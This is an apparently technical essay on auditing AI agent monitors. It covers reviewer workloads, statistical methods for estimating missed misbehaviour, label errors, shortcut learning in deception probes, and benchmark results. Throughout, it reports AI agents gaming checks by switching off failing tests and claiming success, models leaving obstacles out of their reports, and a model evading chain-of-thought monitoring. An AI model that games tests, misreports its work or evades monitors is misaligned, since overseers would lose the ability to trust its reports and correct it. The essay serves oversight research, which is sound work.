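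Anthropic's experience also shows that *s* can fall to zero without anyone noticing. Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité* reports that a setting meant for internal use disabled the company's biological-weapons classifiers on the platforms where contractors rate its models, and stopped the system from recording the classifiers' alerts. This lasted eleven months from May 2025 and affected about 133 million exchanges with some 50,000 contractors.

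These classifiers look for misuse by people, not misbehaviour by agents, but the same thing could happen to any monitor. To a reviewer, a monitor that has stopped working looks much like one that has found nothing wrong. A simple precaution is to compare the number of transcripts the agents produce with the number the monitor scores, using records that don't come from the monitor.

Once Anthropic found the problem, it had Claude Sonnet 5 search all the affected exchanges for high-risk biological content. The model flagged 1,197, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. People read the remaining 62 and a sample of 30 from the tests. They found no clearly worrying malicious use, though a handful of conversations could have had harmful as well as legitimate uses.

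Knowing who had written each exchange removed about 95% of the flags from the main manual review. This check saves reviewers' time with very little effort, and it would also have helped with the many test cases among OpenAI's 1,000 alerts. It relies on testers being trustworthy, but someone who wanted dangerous information could hide among them, so it was sensible to read some of the tests too.

Outside evidence on Anthropic's internal monitoring is limited. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR, but they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic warns models may understand its monitoring better than its researchers believe.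 If so, the company has less reason to be confident that a model couldn't exploit a gap.

### How much reading is left for people?

These workloads are easier to compare per million transcripts. The table again assumes that OpenAI's March monitor had processed 30 million runs and that a reviewer spends half an hour on each case.

| | Cases for people, per million transcripts | Reading time, per million transcripts |
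|---|---|---|
| Invented company with 100 flags a day | 500 | 250 hours |
| OpenAI's coding agents, March 2026 | 33 | 17 hours |
| Anthropic's search of contractor exchanges | 0.7 | 21 minutes |

Half an hour is probably too long for most of the contractor exchanges, which would make Anthropic's figure even lower. The tasks also differ, since Anthropic was searching past exchanges for one kind of dangerous content, while OpenAI was looking for many kinds of misbehaviour as they happened. OpenAI's October system is hard to compare in such a table because much of its cost comes from having people available at short notice.

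A small reviewer workload doesn't necessarily mean the system works well. Adding another model between the monitor and the reviewer usually reduces the number of false alarms people see, but the extra model can also dismiss real cases. If a reviewing model, an investigator and a final automated check each pass on 95% of the real cases they receive, only 86% reach a person. If the three tend to make the same mistakes, fewer real cases are lost, but using all three also helps less.

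If a company also gives reviewers a few cases that the later layers dismissed, it can recover some of what it loses. For example, if people read seven alerts a day, adding three randomly chosen dismissals would take another hour and a half each day. After a month they would have read about 90 dismissals, which should be enough to reveal a frequent mistake by the investigator.

### Do reviewers' verdicts go back into the monitor?

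A reviewer who decides that an alert was wrong produces a label, and usually knows why the monitor made the mistake. Even at OpenAI's seven alerts a day, reviewers would produce more than 200 labels a month. In the tutoring study, two experts substantially improved a set of instructions with only 120 labelled cases, so a similar number might help a reasoning monitor.

It isn't clear how much the companies use reviewers' verdicts to improve their monitors. In March, OpenAI said it wanted to strengthen its monitoring through iteration, which could mean learning from those verdicts or just changing the model. For the October system, it lists several ways to evaluate and improve the monitors: tests on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits of current internal traffic, and red-teaming. The recorded incidents probably involve human judgement, since someone has to establish what happened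 in each. But neither Diario TI nor NDTV Profit describes a routine for using verdicts on individual alerts to update the monitors.

Diario TI reports that OpenAI optimised its monitoring prompt for GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitors based on Sol caught significantly more cases than those based on two related models, GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Luna, and OpenAI acknowledges that the prompt accounts for some of the difference. This shows that the company adjusts its monitors' instructions, but not whether it uses reviewers' verdicts to do so.

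In December, OpenAI described other uses for the monitors' findings. During reinforcement learning, it tracks how often the monitors flag misbehaviour and uses this to help decide whether to continue, change or pause a run. It doesn't lower the reward for flagged samples or remove them from training, to avoid the concealment described earlier. Findings from internal work also help the company see where to strengthen its safeguards. The December post doesn't mention updating the monitors with reviewers' verdicts.

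One of OpenAI's published cases shows why it helps for reviewers to record the reason for a verdict. A user told an agent not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent took this to include monitoring notifications and disabled some security alerts. If the reviewer records only "misbehaviour", a later version of the monitor might learn to flag any agent that changes its notification settings. If the reviewer instead writes that the agent turned off a safeguard because it applied an instruction too broadly, the team can add that to the policy.

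Anthropic's search of the contractor exchanges produced at least 92 human reviews, which could help test the next version of its classifier, though Clubic's account of the search doesn't mention this use. Because the reviewers found no clearly malicious conversations, their reviews could mainly help train the classifier to reduce false alarms and would be of little use for training it to catch attacks it might miss.

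### Changes since November 2026

OpenAI signed agreements on 16 November with four outside assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo is sending a team of six to work inside OpenAI for four months. The team will examine whether OpenAI's models have tried to work against the company during internal use, and whether the reasoning behind such an attempt would be detectable. OpenAI has agreed to give the team access to its monitoring systems and the behaviour they have flagged, which should allow outsiders to check some of the reviewers' decisions.

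thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Apollo plans to publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, though not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how any removals affect its conclusions.

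Two days after signing those agreements, OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which presents monitoring as one safeguard alongside model alignment, isolated environments and measures that block actions. Relying on several safeguards makes sense given what OpenAI found in its next models. According to the system card quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, both models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave known obstacles out of their reports, and GPT-6.2 Astra was better at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests. If an agent leaves out an obstacle and its reasoning also looks harmless, a reviewer may never see the case, so checking reports against test results and system logs will probably become more important.

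## How can one estimate what a monitor misses?

Reviewers can work out a monitor's precision from its flags, but not its recall, because they don't see the cases it missed. In the earlier example of a million transcripts, the monitor flagged 90 real cases, so its recall is 90 ÷ (90 + missed cases). Reviewers would see the same flags whether it missed 10 cases (90% recall) or 910 (9% recall).

### Review bias

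Medical screening tests have the same problem, called verification bias. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* gives the example of the PSA blood test for prostate cancer. Doctors recommend a biopsy, which gives the definitive answer, only to men whose PSA is above a threshold, so they know little about cancer in men below it. Leaving out people who never had the definitive test makes a screening test look better at finding disease and worse at clearing healthy people, as *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* explains.

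A team that used only flagged transcripts would get a recall and a false-positive rate of 100%, because every transcript in its data has a flag. Those figures are obviously implausible, but the error is harder to notice when the data also include a few unflagged transcripts that users complained about. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review of 112 studies from major medical journals, 54% of which had verification bias.

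Retraining on reviewers' verdicts alone preserves the monitor's blind spots. If the monitor never flags agents that run three tests out of forty and claim success, the verdicts include no examples of them. The next version might raise half as many false flags, doubling its precision from 0.9% to about 1.8%, and still miss every one of those agents. Adding unflagged traffic to the training set and labeling it all harmless trains the monitor to keep missing them.

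### What a clean sample shows

The direct remedy is to label an audit sample of unflagged transcripts. Suppose the team draws 3,000 at random and finds no misbehaviour. If a share *p* of the unflagged transcripts shows misbehaviour, the chance that *n* random ones are all harmless is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The largest *p* that the team can't rule out with 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

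(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

This is called the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* takes it from a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley and recommends it to surgeons, who might otherwise assume a technique is safe because nothing has gone wrong yet.

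With 3,000 clean labels, *p* could be as high as 0.1%. The example has 989,911 unflagged transcripts, so the monitor could have missed about 990 cases, and its recall could be as low as 90 ÷ (90 + 990), or 8%. The sample looks much the same for a good monitor and a bad one:

| Cases missed | Recall | Chance that 3,000 random labels are all clean |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 97% |
| 90 | 50% | 76% |
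| 360 | 20% | 34% |
| 990 | 8% | 5% |

To show that the monitor missed at most 10 cases, the team needs *p* to be no more than 10 ÷ 989,911, which takes about 297,000 clean labels. At 3 minutes each, that is about eight years of work for one person. (The rule assumes an unlimited supply of transcripts. Because 297,000 is almost a third of this supply, an exact calculation needs only about 240,000.) The monitor in the example missed 10 cases, and a sample of 297,000 would contain about three of them, so it would almost certainly fail the test. A monitor is likely to pass only if it misses almost nothing.

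Finding one missed case doesn't help much either, because each transcript in the sample of 3,000 stands for 330 unflagged ones. The best estimate of recall is 100% if the sample contains no missed cases, but 90 ÷ (90 + 330), or 21%, if it contains one. This is why the title of the medical paper on PSA testing describes the usual corrections as inadequate when a test has few false negatives.

The figure of 990 is an upper limit, and treating it as an estimate causes trouble. If the company compared two monitors by their upper limits, it would choose whichever had the larger audit sample. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that such cautious bounds can lead to bad decisions later, and that it is better to start from a prior, an explicit assumption about how likely each value of *p* was before anyone looked. The choice of prior matters a great deal when the sample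 is clean. A uniform prior, which treats every value of *p* as equally likely, gives an average of 330 missed cases. The Jeffreys prior, another standard choice meant to be neutral, gives 165. A prior based on last year's audits would be more defensible than either, as long as the agents haven't changed much since.

### Sampling by score

A random sample spends nearly all its labels on transcripts that look plainly harmless. The team can instead sample more heavily where the monitor's score is high, just below the threshold, and correct for this afterwards. If πᵢ is the probability that transcript *i* enters the sample, and *y*ᵢ is 1 if it shows misbehaviour and 0 otherwise, the inverse-probability estimator is

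missed cases ≈ Σ *y*ᵢ ÷ πᵢ

where the sum runs over the labelled transcripts. A case that had a 15% chance of selection counts as 6.7 cases, for itself and the similar ones that the team didn't draw. The estimate is right on average whatever the scores are like, provided that every transcript had some chance of selection and the team recorded it.

Suppose the team labels 1,500 of the 10,000 highest-scoring unflagged transcripts and 1,500 of the other 979,911. The typical error (one standard error) in the estimated number of missed cases depends on where the ten real ones are:

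| Location of the ten missed cases | 3,000 labels at random | 1,500 from each group |
|---|---|---|
| All among the 10,000 highest scores | 57 | 7.5 |
| Eight there, two elsewhere | 57 | 37 |
| All elsewhere | 57 | 81 |

The 3,000 weighted labels give an estimate as precise as about 148,000 random labels would in the first row, but only about 1,500 in the last. Weighted sampling therefore saves labels when the monitor scores its missed cases higher than most harmless transcripts, and wastes them when the monitor has a blind spot. The rule of three also gives a looser upper bound, because with only 1,500 clean labels from the lower-scoring group, that group could still contain about 1,960 cases.

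Social media companies use this approach to measure how common rule-breaking content is. *Estimating the prevalence of rare events* (Liu, 2019) describes YouTube's version. Getting the error below 20% takes about 100 confirmed violations, and for rarer kinds of violation a uniform sample often contained none. The best sampling rate for items with a given score is proportional to the square root of the share of those items that break the rules. If the team expects eight of its ten missed cases in the top group, this rule puts only about 500 of the 3,000 labels there and the rest in the other group, which reduces the error from 37 to 31. Even with a fairly good score, most of the labels should go to transcripts that look harmless.

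YouTube's method also mixes in a share of purely random sampling, between 10% and 50%, in case the scores are misleading or uploaders learn to avoid them. OpenAI takes a similar precaution by sampling a random 5% of the traffic that its probes didn't flag. Liu warns that standard confidence intervals are often too narrow with so few violations. If the team finds one case in the top group and none in the other, the usual formula gives about 7 missed cases, plus or minus 12, and leaves out the 1,960 that might be in the lower-scoring group.

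Pinterest has run a daily system of this kind for over a year, described in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026). The system weights each item by its views and its risk score, and adds a small constant so that every item has some chance of selection. The paper also reports an effective sample size, (Σ *a*ᵢ)² ÷ Σ *a*ᵢ², where *a*ᵢ is the weight of item *i* in the estimate. For the 3,000 labels above, it is about 1,530, so if the scores turned out to be uninformative, those labels would be about as useful as 1,530 drawn without the scores. Across its policies, Pinterest found only a weak correlation between measured violations and confirmed user reports, so complaints would be a poor substitute for the audit.

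Unequal sampling reduces the number of labels needed to measure rare violations, but that number can still be large. Meta samples some parts of its services more heavily to calculate its *prevalence metric*, yet still needs very large samples for violations that people rarely see. *Needle in a Haystack* (Marchant and Rubinstein, 2020) updates the sampling weights as labels arrive, for problems where as few as one item in a million belongs to the class of interest. *Low-Shot Validation* (2021) uses weighted samples to estimate a classifier's F-score on rare categories. These methods would help most with a monitor whose scores are informative but badly calibrated.

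For faults that no score picks out, the team needs another way to find candidates. Without using labelled examples of misbehaviour, *Hodoscope* (2026) looks for patterns in agents' behaviour and passes them to people to review. It measures how many actions a person must read before finding a problem, and deliberately reports no precision or recall. The method could turn up the agents that ran three tests out of forty, but it can't be used to estimate how many there are, because it doesn't sample transcripts with known probabilities.

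### Correcting the monitor's own count

The team may also want the base rate, which gives the number of missed cases once it subtracts the 90 it has found. The share of transcripts flagged is a bad estimate of the base rate. If θ is the true base rate, *r* the recall and *f* the false-positive rate, the monitor flags a share

*p* = *r*θ + *f*(1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which epidemiologists have used since 1978 for imperfect medical tests:

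θ = (*p* − *f*) ÷ (*r* − *f*)

In the example, *p* is 1.0089%, *r* is 90% and *f* is 1%, so θ is 0.0089% ÷ 89% = 0.01%, which is correct. If the team believed the false-positive rate was 1% but it was actually 0.95%, the base rate for the same number of flags would be 0.0589% ÷ 89.05% = 0.066%. That is 6.6 times as high, or 661 cases instead of 100. With a false-positive rate of 1.05%, the estimate would be negative. Measuring *f* to within even 0.05 percentage points takes about 150,000 correctly labelled harmless transcripts.

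Dobi and colleagues apply the correction once the labelling model's false-positive rate exceeds about a tenth of the measured share of violations. By that standard the company needs it, since false flags make up 99% of its count. But a small error in *f* also distorts the corrected estimate most in such cases. Pinterest mainly guards against this by tuning the labelling model's prompt to produce few false positives.

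If reviewers have read all the flags, the company doesn't need *f*. It knows the monitor caught 90 real cases, so if recall is 90%, there are 90 ÷ 0.9 = 100 in total and the monitor missed 10. But the company has to estimate recall from labelled misbehaviour, such as planted cases, which may be easier to catch than real ones. If the monitor's recall on real cases is only 45%, there are 200 of them and it missed 110.

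### Combining model labels with human ones

Prediction-powered inference uses a model's labels on a large set of transcripts and people's labels on a small random one. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, give this estimate of an average:

θ̂ = (1/*N*) Σ *ŷ*ᵢ − (1/*n*) Σ (*ŷ*ⱼ − *y*ⱼ)

The first sum covers the *N* transcripts that only the model labelled, and *ŷ* is the model's label. The second covers the *n* that people labelled as well, and *y* is the human label. It measures how far the model is wrong on average, and the formula subtracts that error. The 95% interval is

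θ̂ ± 1.96 √(σ²(*ŷ* − *y*) ÷ *n* + σ²(*ŷ*) ÷ *N*)

where σ² is a variance. With *N* very large, the width depends almost entirely on how much the model's errors vary. People's labels alone would give σ²(*y*) ÷ *n* under the root, so the method helps when the errors vary less than the labels themselves.

The method works whatever the model's biases, but it assumes that people labelled a random sample of the same traffic, that the model didn't learn from those labels, and that the labels are right. Transcripts collected with a filter don't meet the first condition unless the team corrects for the sampling probabilities.

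Suppose a company wants to estimate how often its chatbot flatters users, and the true rate is 20% of conversations. A model labels a million conversations with 90% recall and a 5% false-positive rate, so it flags 22% as flattery. People also label a random 1,000 of these conversations, and the model's rate on that sample is two percentage points higher than theirs. Subtracting this difference from 22% gives an estimate of 20%. The margin of error is 1.5 percentage points, compared with 2.5 for the human labels alone. Without the model, the company would need about 2,700 human labels to get the same margin.

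A refinement called PPI++ multiplies the model's labels by a weight λ, which the team sets low when the model is uninformative. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that any fixed λ keeps the estimate unbiased, and that a suitable one guarantees a variance no higher than that of the human labels alone. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compare these methods and derive their variances for yes-or-no labels. Applied to the flattering chatbot and to the million transcripts, their formulas show how many ordinary human labels 1,000 labels are worth under each method, assuming unlimited model labels:

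| Method | Flattery: base rate 20%, false-positive rate 5% | Misbehaviour: base rate 0.01%, false-positive rate 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 2,060 | 8 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 2,700 | 10 |
| PPI++ with the best λ | 3,060 | 1,008 |

For rare misbehaviour, the monitor adds almost nothing, and two of the methods discard about 99% of the information in the human labels. The best λ is 0.009, so PPI++ gives the monitor almost no weight. Even 1,008 labels are far too few, since a random sample of that size has only about a one-in-ten chance of containing at least one case. The monitor adds so little because its false-positive rate is too high. A second model with the same recall but a false-positive rate of 0.005% would make 1,000 human labels as informative as about 2,400.

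The team can also choose which transcripts people label. *Active Statistical Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2024) sends people the cases on which the model is uncertain and still gets valid confidence intervals. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) reports that this method beats uniform sampling when the uncertainty scores reflect the model's errors, but gives very noisy estimates when they don't. A monitor with a blind spot confidently scores some harmful transcripts as harmless, so its uncertainty is a poor guide to the errors the audit is meant to find.

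### Tests on language-model judges

Most recent work on these corrections concerns language-model judges, which grade other models' answers. A reasoning monitor does a similar job, but the behaviour it looks for is usually much rarer.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applied the Rogan–Gladen correction to Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two models gave the better reply. GPT-4.1-mini acted as the judge, and its raw verdicts were noticeably biased for all six models. After correction, the bias was close to zero, and the 95% intervals contained the right answer 95–99% of the time but were 18 to 27 percentage points wide. None of the seven judges tested on this data was accurate enough for the corrected estimate to beat counting the human labels alone, although GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

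Lee and colleagues prefer Rogan–Gladen because it remains unbiased when the labelled set and the traffic have different base rates, as they usually do for a monitor. Prediction-powered inference is biased in that case unless the team reweights the labels. Chen and colleagues favour prediction-powered methods because they give narrower intervals when the labels are a random sample. Both are right under their own assumptions. A team with a random audit sample should use PPI++, a prediction-powered method. A team with only a filtered set has to rely on Rogan–Gladen and assume that the monitor's error rates are the same in that set as in the traffic.

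A judge's error rates measured on one model can be badly wrong for another, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows. On biology questions, one judge's recall minus its false-positive rate was 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 for answers from Gemma 3 12B. In one comparison, correcting the result with reused error rates put the wrong model ahead with high confidence. A company that reuses last year's error rates to decide whether its new coding agent misbehaves less could make the same mistake. Fiedler recommends checking that recall minus the false-positive rate is high and stable across models. The monitor in the example scores an excellent 0.89, so this check wouldn't reveal that its base-rate estimate is nearly useless.

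*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) shows the correction working on something common enough to measure. GPT-5.4 judged whether 65,704 pairs of comments on scientific papers were similar. On 164 pairs labelled by people, it recognised 61 of the 70 similar pairs and wrongly marked 3 of the other 94 as similar. The researchers repeatedly resampled the papers and these error rates to calculate uncertainty intervals. Three errors in 94 are compatible with a false-positive rate from about 1% to 9%. That uncertainty is tolerable when many pairs are similar, but it would make the estimate useless if only one in 10,000 were.

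### When the human labels are wrong

All these estimates rely on people's labels being correct. Suppose annotators recognise every real case but also wrongly mark 0.1% of harmless transcripts as misbehaviour, which would be an excellent error rate in most labelling projects. Over the million transcripts, this adds about 1,000 false cases to the 100 real ones. The monitor flags 90 of the real cases but only about 10 of the false ones, so it appears to have caught 100 cases out of 1,100, and its measured recall falls from 90% to 9%.

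The table shows what each method would give on average over many samples, first with perfect labels and then with each kind of mistake.

| Estimate | Correct labels | Annotators miss half of real cases | Annotators wrongly mark 0.1% of harmless ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most cases missed, after 3,000 clean labels | 990 | 1,980 | Only a 5% chance of a clean sample, even with nothing to find |
| Cases missed, weighted sampling | 10 | 5 | 1,000 |
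| Base rate, Rogan–Gladen | 0.01% | 0.005% | 0.11% |
| Base rate, prediction-powered inference | 0.01% | 0.005% | 0.11% |

Weighted sampling is particularly sensitive to labeling errors in a single audit, because one wrong label in the lower-scoring group above counts as 653 missed cases. Rogan–Gladen fails because the team uses the faulty labels to measure the monitor's recall, and prediction-powered inference fails because it adjusts the model's labels to match people's.

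Wrong marks take little time to fix because annotators make so few marks in total. In an audit of 297,000 transcripts, a 0.1% error rate produces about 300 wrong marks. A second person could check them all in 15 hours, compared with nearly 15,000 hours for the first reading. When a measurement jumps, Dobi and colleagues similarly send the items that most influence the estimate to experts.

Missed cases are harder to fix, because nobody rereads a transcript that an annotator has passed, and people miss more when there is less to find. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analysed experiments in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and non-cancerous. When 10% of the images were cancerous, individuals missed 51.1% of the cancerous ones. Majority votes among seven people missed even more, because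 adding voters makes a group less accurate when each voter is more likely to be wrong than right. Only about 0.001% of the unflagged transcripts in the example show misbehaviour, so annotators may miss an even larger share, although a disabled test is probably easier to recognise than an abnormal cell.

In a field experiment on a medical labelling platform, Epping and colleagues varied the practice images on which workers received feedback, while keeping the share of cancerous cells among the unlabelled images at 20%. Workers missed fewer cancerous cells when half of the practice images showed them. Asking for a probability instead of a yes or no also helped. An audit team can use both methods. It can also mix transcripts with known misbehaviour into the sample to measure how many its annotators catch. If the annotators catch 40 out of 80, the team should double its upper limit on missed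 cases.

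## Does the monitor detect the intended behaviour or only something correlated with it?

Transcripts with known misbehaviour can test the monitor as well as the annotators, but a monitor that catches them may have learned to detect something other than the misbehaviour. Suppose a company wants a monitor for deception but has too few real examples. It asks a model to play characters who lie, such as a salesman hiding a fault in a car, and collects 1,000 of these transcripts. It uses 1,000 ordinary conversations as the honest examples. A monitor can separate the two sets perfectly by recognising the invented names and dramatic dialogue of role-play, without learning anything about deception.

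If all the deceptive transcripts in a monitor's training data are role-play and none of the harmless ones are, the monitor may learn to detect role-play instead of deception. Researchers call this shortcut learning, where a model relies on a feature that predicts the label in its training data but not in use. A test set from the same source has the same flaw, so a monitor that flags only role-play would get a recall of 100% and a false-positive rate of 0% on it. Suppose that 2% of real conversations are role-play, and that deception is no more common in role-play than elsewhere. The monitor would then flag 2% of deceptive transcripts and 2% of harmless ones, no better than flagging at random. For example, it would flag a user writing a detective story but miss a coding agent that switched off two tests and reported success.

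The team needs transcripts of honest role-play and of deception outside role-play, so that role-play style no longer predicts the label. More transcripts like the ones it already has wouldn't help.

### Four versions of one run

A matched pair is two transcripts that differ only in the behaviour the monitor should detect. The team can start from one real run of the coding agent and edit it into several versions, changing what the agent did, what it reported, or both:

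| | Reports only that "all tests pass" | Explains exactly what it did |
|---|---|---|
| Repaired the program | Harmless | Harmless |
| Switched off two failing tests | Misleading | Harmless |

(The agent in the bottom right might have broken some other rule, but it didn't mislead anyone.)

In this example, a run is misleading when the agent disables tests and says "all tests pass". A monitor that flags every run with disabled tests has 100% recall, and so does one that flags every run containing the phrase. If all the harmless runs in the test set had neither feature, both monitors would also have a false-positive rate of zero. Harmless runs with only one of the features expose these shortcuts, because one of the monitors wrongly flags them.

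For pairs of one misleading run and one harmless run, the team should count how often the monitor flags both, neither, or only the misleading one. If it often flags both, that suggests it reacts to something the runs share, such as the subject. Separate flag totals for misleading and harmless runs don't show how often both runs in a pair were flagged.

Difficult harmless cases also test whether a monitor detects the behaviour itself, and they don't need an exactly matched counterpart. They contain features that often accompany the behaviour, so a monitor that relies on those features would flag them. For deception, they could include a novelist's dialogue between two liars, an agent that made an honest mistake, and one that switched off tests with the user's permission. The team should report the false-positive rate on these cases separately, since they are too rare in ordinary traffic to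 affect the overall rate much.

A third check is to remove a suspected cue and see whether the monitor's score changes. McKenzie and colleagues did this by deleting "emergency" from a question about a food delivery. The team can also train a simple classifier on only a part of the transcript that shouldn't determine the label, such as the system prompt, which contains the developer's instructions to the model. If that classifier predicts the labels well, the monitor could be using the same information.

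### Which shortcuts did deception probes learn?

Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues found in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) that several published probes for lies and deception rely on shortcuts of this kind. They had three open models answer about 1,500 factual questions twice, once as an ordinary assistant and once while playing one of 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. The first author checked by hand that the assistant's answers were true and that the characters' answers fitted their beliefs.

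The researchers then applied eight probes from earlier work. In one test, each answer followed the system prompt that had produced it. This test was too easy because every false answer followed a prompt that set up a character, so a probe could get a perfect score by recognising the prompt. In a stricter test, the true and false answers followed the same character's prompt.

Three further tests reversed cues that usually accompany the truth:

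- **Likelihood.** Models usually find true answers more likely than false ones. The researchers showed the model earlier questions with wrong answers and a scoring rule that rewarded them, which made a false answer more likely.
- **The character's belief.** The prompt described a character who privately believes, for example, that 7 × 6 = 13, but didn't tell the model to say so.
- **Compliance.** Asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets, the model had either "(13)", which is correct but breaks the instruction, or "[11]", which is wrong but follows it.

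The table gives the AUROC for Llama-3.3-70B, which here is the probability that a probe rates a true answer as more truthful than a false one. A score of 0.5 is no better than random guessing, and a score near 0 means the probe nearly always rates the false answer as more truthful.

| What the probe learned from | Own prompts | Same prompt | Likelihood | Belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
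| Characters with a reason to lie or tell the truth | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| True and false replies to identical prompts | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| The researchers' new training set | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The probe trained on role-play scores well in the first column but worse in every other test. It still does better than chance when both answers follow the same prompt, so it learned something about truth as well as the cues. The "Did you lie?" probe falls from 0.901 to 0.328. The first column alone gives no reason to prefer any of the three older probes to the others.

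Matched pairs can still differ in a way the team overlooked, as the probe in the third row shows. Its training set had almost 130,000 replies, with a true and a false reply to each prompt, so the probe could not infer the label from the prompt alone. But the true replies repeated information in the prompt and the false ones contradicted it. The probe may have learned to detect agreement with the prompt, which would explain why it almost always preferred "[11]" to "(13)".

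The new probe learned from simple true and false statements, plus questions where the prompt told the model to answer wrongly, so following instructions no longer went with telling the truth. Its perfect scores on the last three tests are unsurprising, since von Klinski and colleagues designed the training data to remove those shortcuts. The 0.976 score is better evidence because the questions and characters were new to the probe. The researchers expect that other shortcuts remain. On a newer model, Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on all three cue tests but only 0.171 when both answers followed the same prompt. The experiments also covered only single questions and models of up to 70 billion parameters, not agents working for hours.

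Whether these failures matter depends on the written policy. The researchers count an answer as a lie if it contradicts what the model says as an ordinary assistant, even when it is role-playing a flat-earther. They chose this definition because the answer may mislead a user whatever the model's internal reason for giving it. A company that defines deception as leaving someone with a false belief might consider role-play harmless when the user asked for it, and would then want a monitor that ignores it. It should label the role-play cases by its own definition before deciding that a probe has failed.

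### AutoMonitor-Bench

For monitors that read text, the most direct test of matched pairs comes from Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *AutoMonitor-Bench*. They collected 1,505 examples of misbehaviour and gave each one a harmless partner from the same task, for a total of 3,010. They used three categories:

| Category | Examples | How the researchers made the pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and permission violations | 1,172 | Better and worse replies to harmful requests, judged by people; secure and insecure code for the same task |
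| Sycophancy and bias | 962 | The same model answered correctly without a misleading hint and wrongly with it |
| Specification gaming | 876 | Two experts agreed that the model had exploited a loophole to look successful without doing the task |

The pairs are closely but not perfectly matched. In the sycophancy category, the harmless answer is right and the biased one is wrong, so a monitor could separate them by solving the problem itself and ignoring how the model reached its answer. In the first category, some labels come from people's preferences between two replies, and the less preferred reply isn't always a violation.

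Yang and colleagues tested 22 language models as monitors, 12 proprietary and 10 open, and mostly chose ones that cost less than $10 per million output tokens. The miss rate, which is 100% minus recall, ranged from under 10% to about 70%. GPT-5-Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed relatively little, while most open models missed a large share. Monitors that missed less tended to raise more false alarms, with a correlation of −0.54 between the two rates. These models are smaller or older than the GPT-5.4 Thinking monitor OpenAI was using in March 2026, so the best current systems probably make fewer errors.

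The monitors' performance differed between categories more than a single average would suggest. They were best at catching safety and permission violations. They missed much more sycophancy and bias, but rarely raised false alarms about either. Specification gaming was in between, and results varied widely from model to model.

The researchers also tested whether training would help. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, on up to 153,581 examples of misbehaviour and harmless work. The examples were relatively easy to produce, and none of the solutions appeared in the test set.

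| Training examples | On the kind it was trained on | On other kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | Misses fell from 59% to 0%, with 3% false alarms | Missed 86% of specification gaming in code |
| Sycophancy and bias in question answering | Few misses | Few misses almost everywhere, but 64–93% false alarms across the tests |
| All 153,581 | Better at finding safety violations, with fewer false alarms overall | Missed 70% of unseen specification gaming, compared with 49% before training |

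The training therefore did not help the monitors detect unseen kinds of misbehaviour, and often made them worse at it. The first monitor had apparently learned to recognise insecure code, which does not help it catch a program that games its tests, because such a program can be secure. The second flagged almost everything, which gives a low miss rate even if the monitor cannot recognise misbehaviour. A larger model, Qwen3-8B, showed the same pattern.

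A team can run this test on its own monitor by leaving one kind of misbehaviour out of training and measuring recall on that kind alone. For example, the invoicing company could train on agents that disable tests and hold out agents that run only three of forty tests. Recall on the held-out kind is a much better guide to how the monitor will handle new kinds of misbehaviour than recall on a random split. It may still be too high, because the same people chose both kinds.

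### Are the monitor's reasons right?

A reasoning monitor can give the right verdict for a bad reason. It might flag the misleading run because the agent edited a configuration file, and never mention the false report. This counts towards recall, but the monitor will probably miss an agent that misleads its user without editing that file.

Suppose the monitor flags 90 of 100 misleading runs and an annotator reads the reasons it gives. If the reasons for 63 of those flags identify the false report and the evidence against it, the monitor caught 63% of the misleading runs for a reason that should carry over to new cases. The annotator should check that any quoted passage is in the transcript and supports the verdict. For a sample of flags, the team can then remove or correct the quoted passage and run the monitor again. If the verdict doesn't change, the passage probably didn't produce it.

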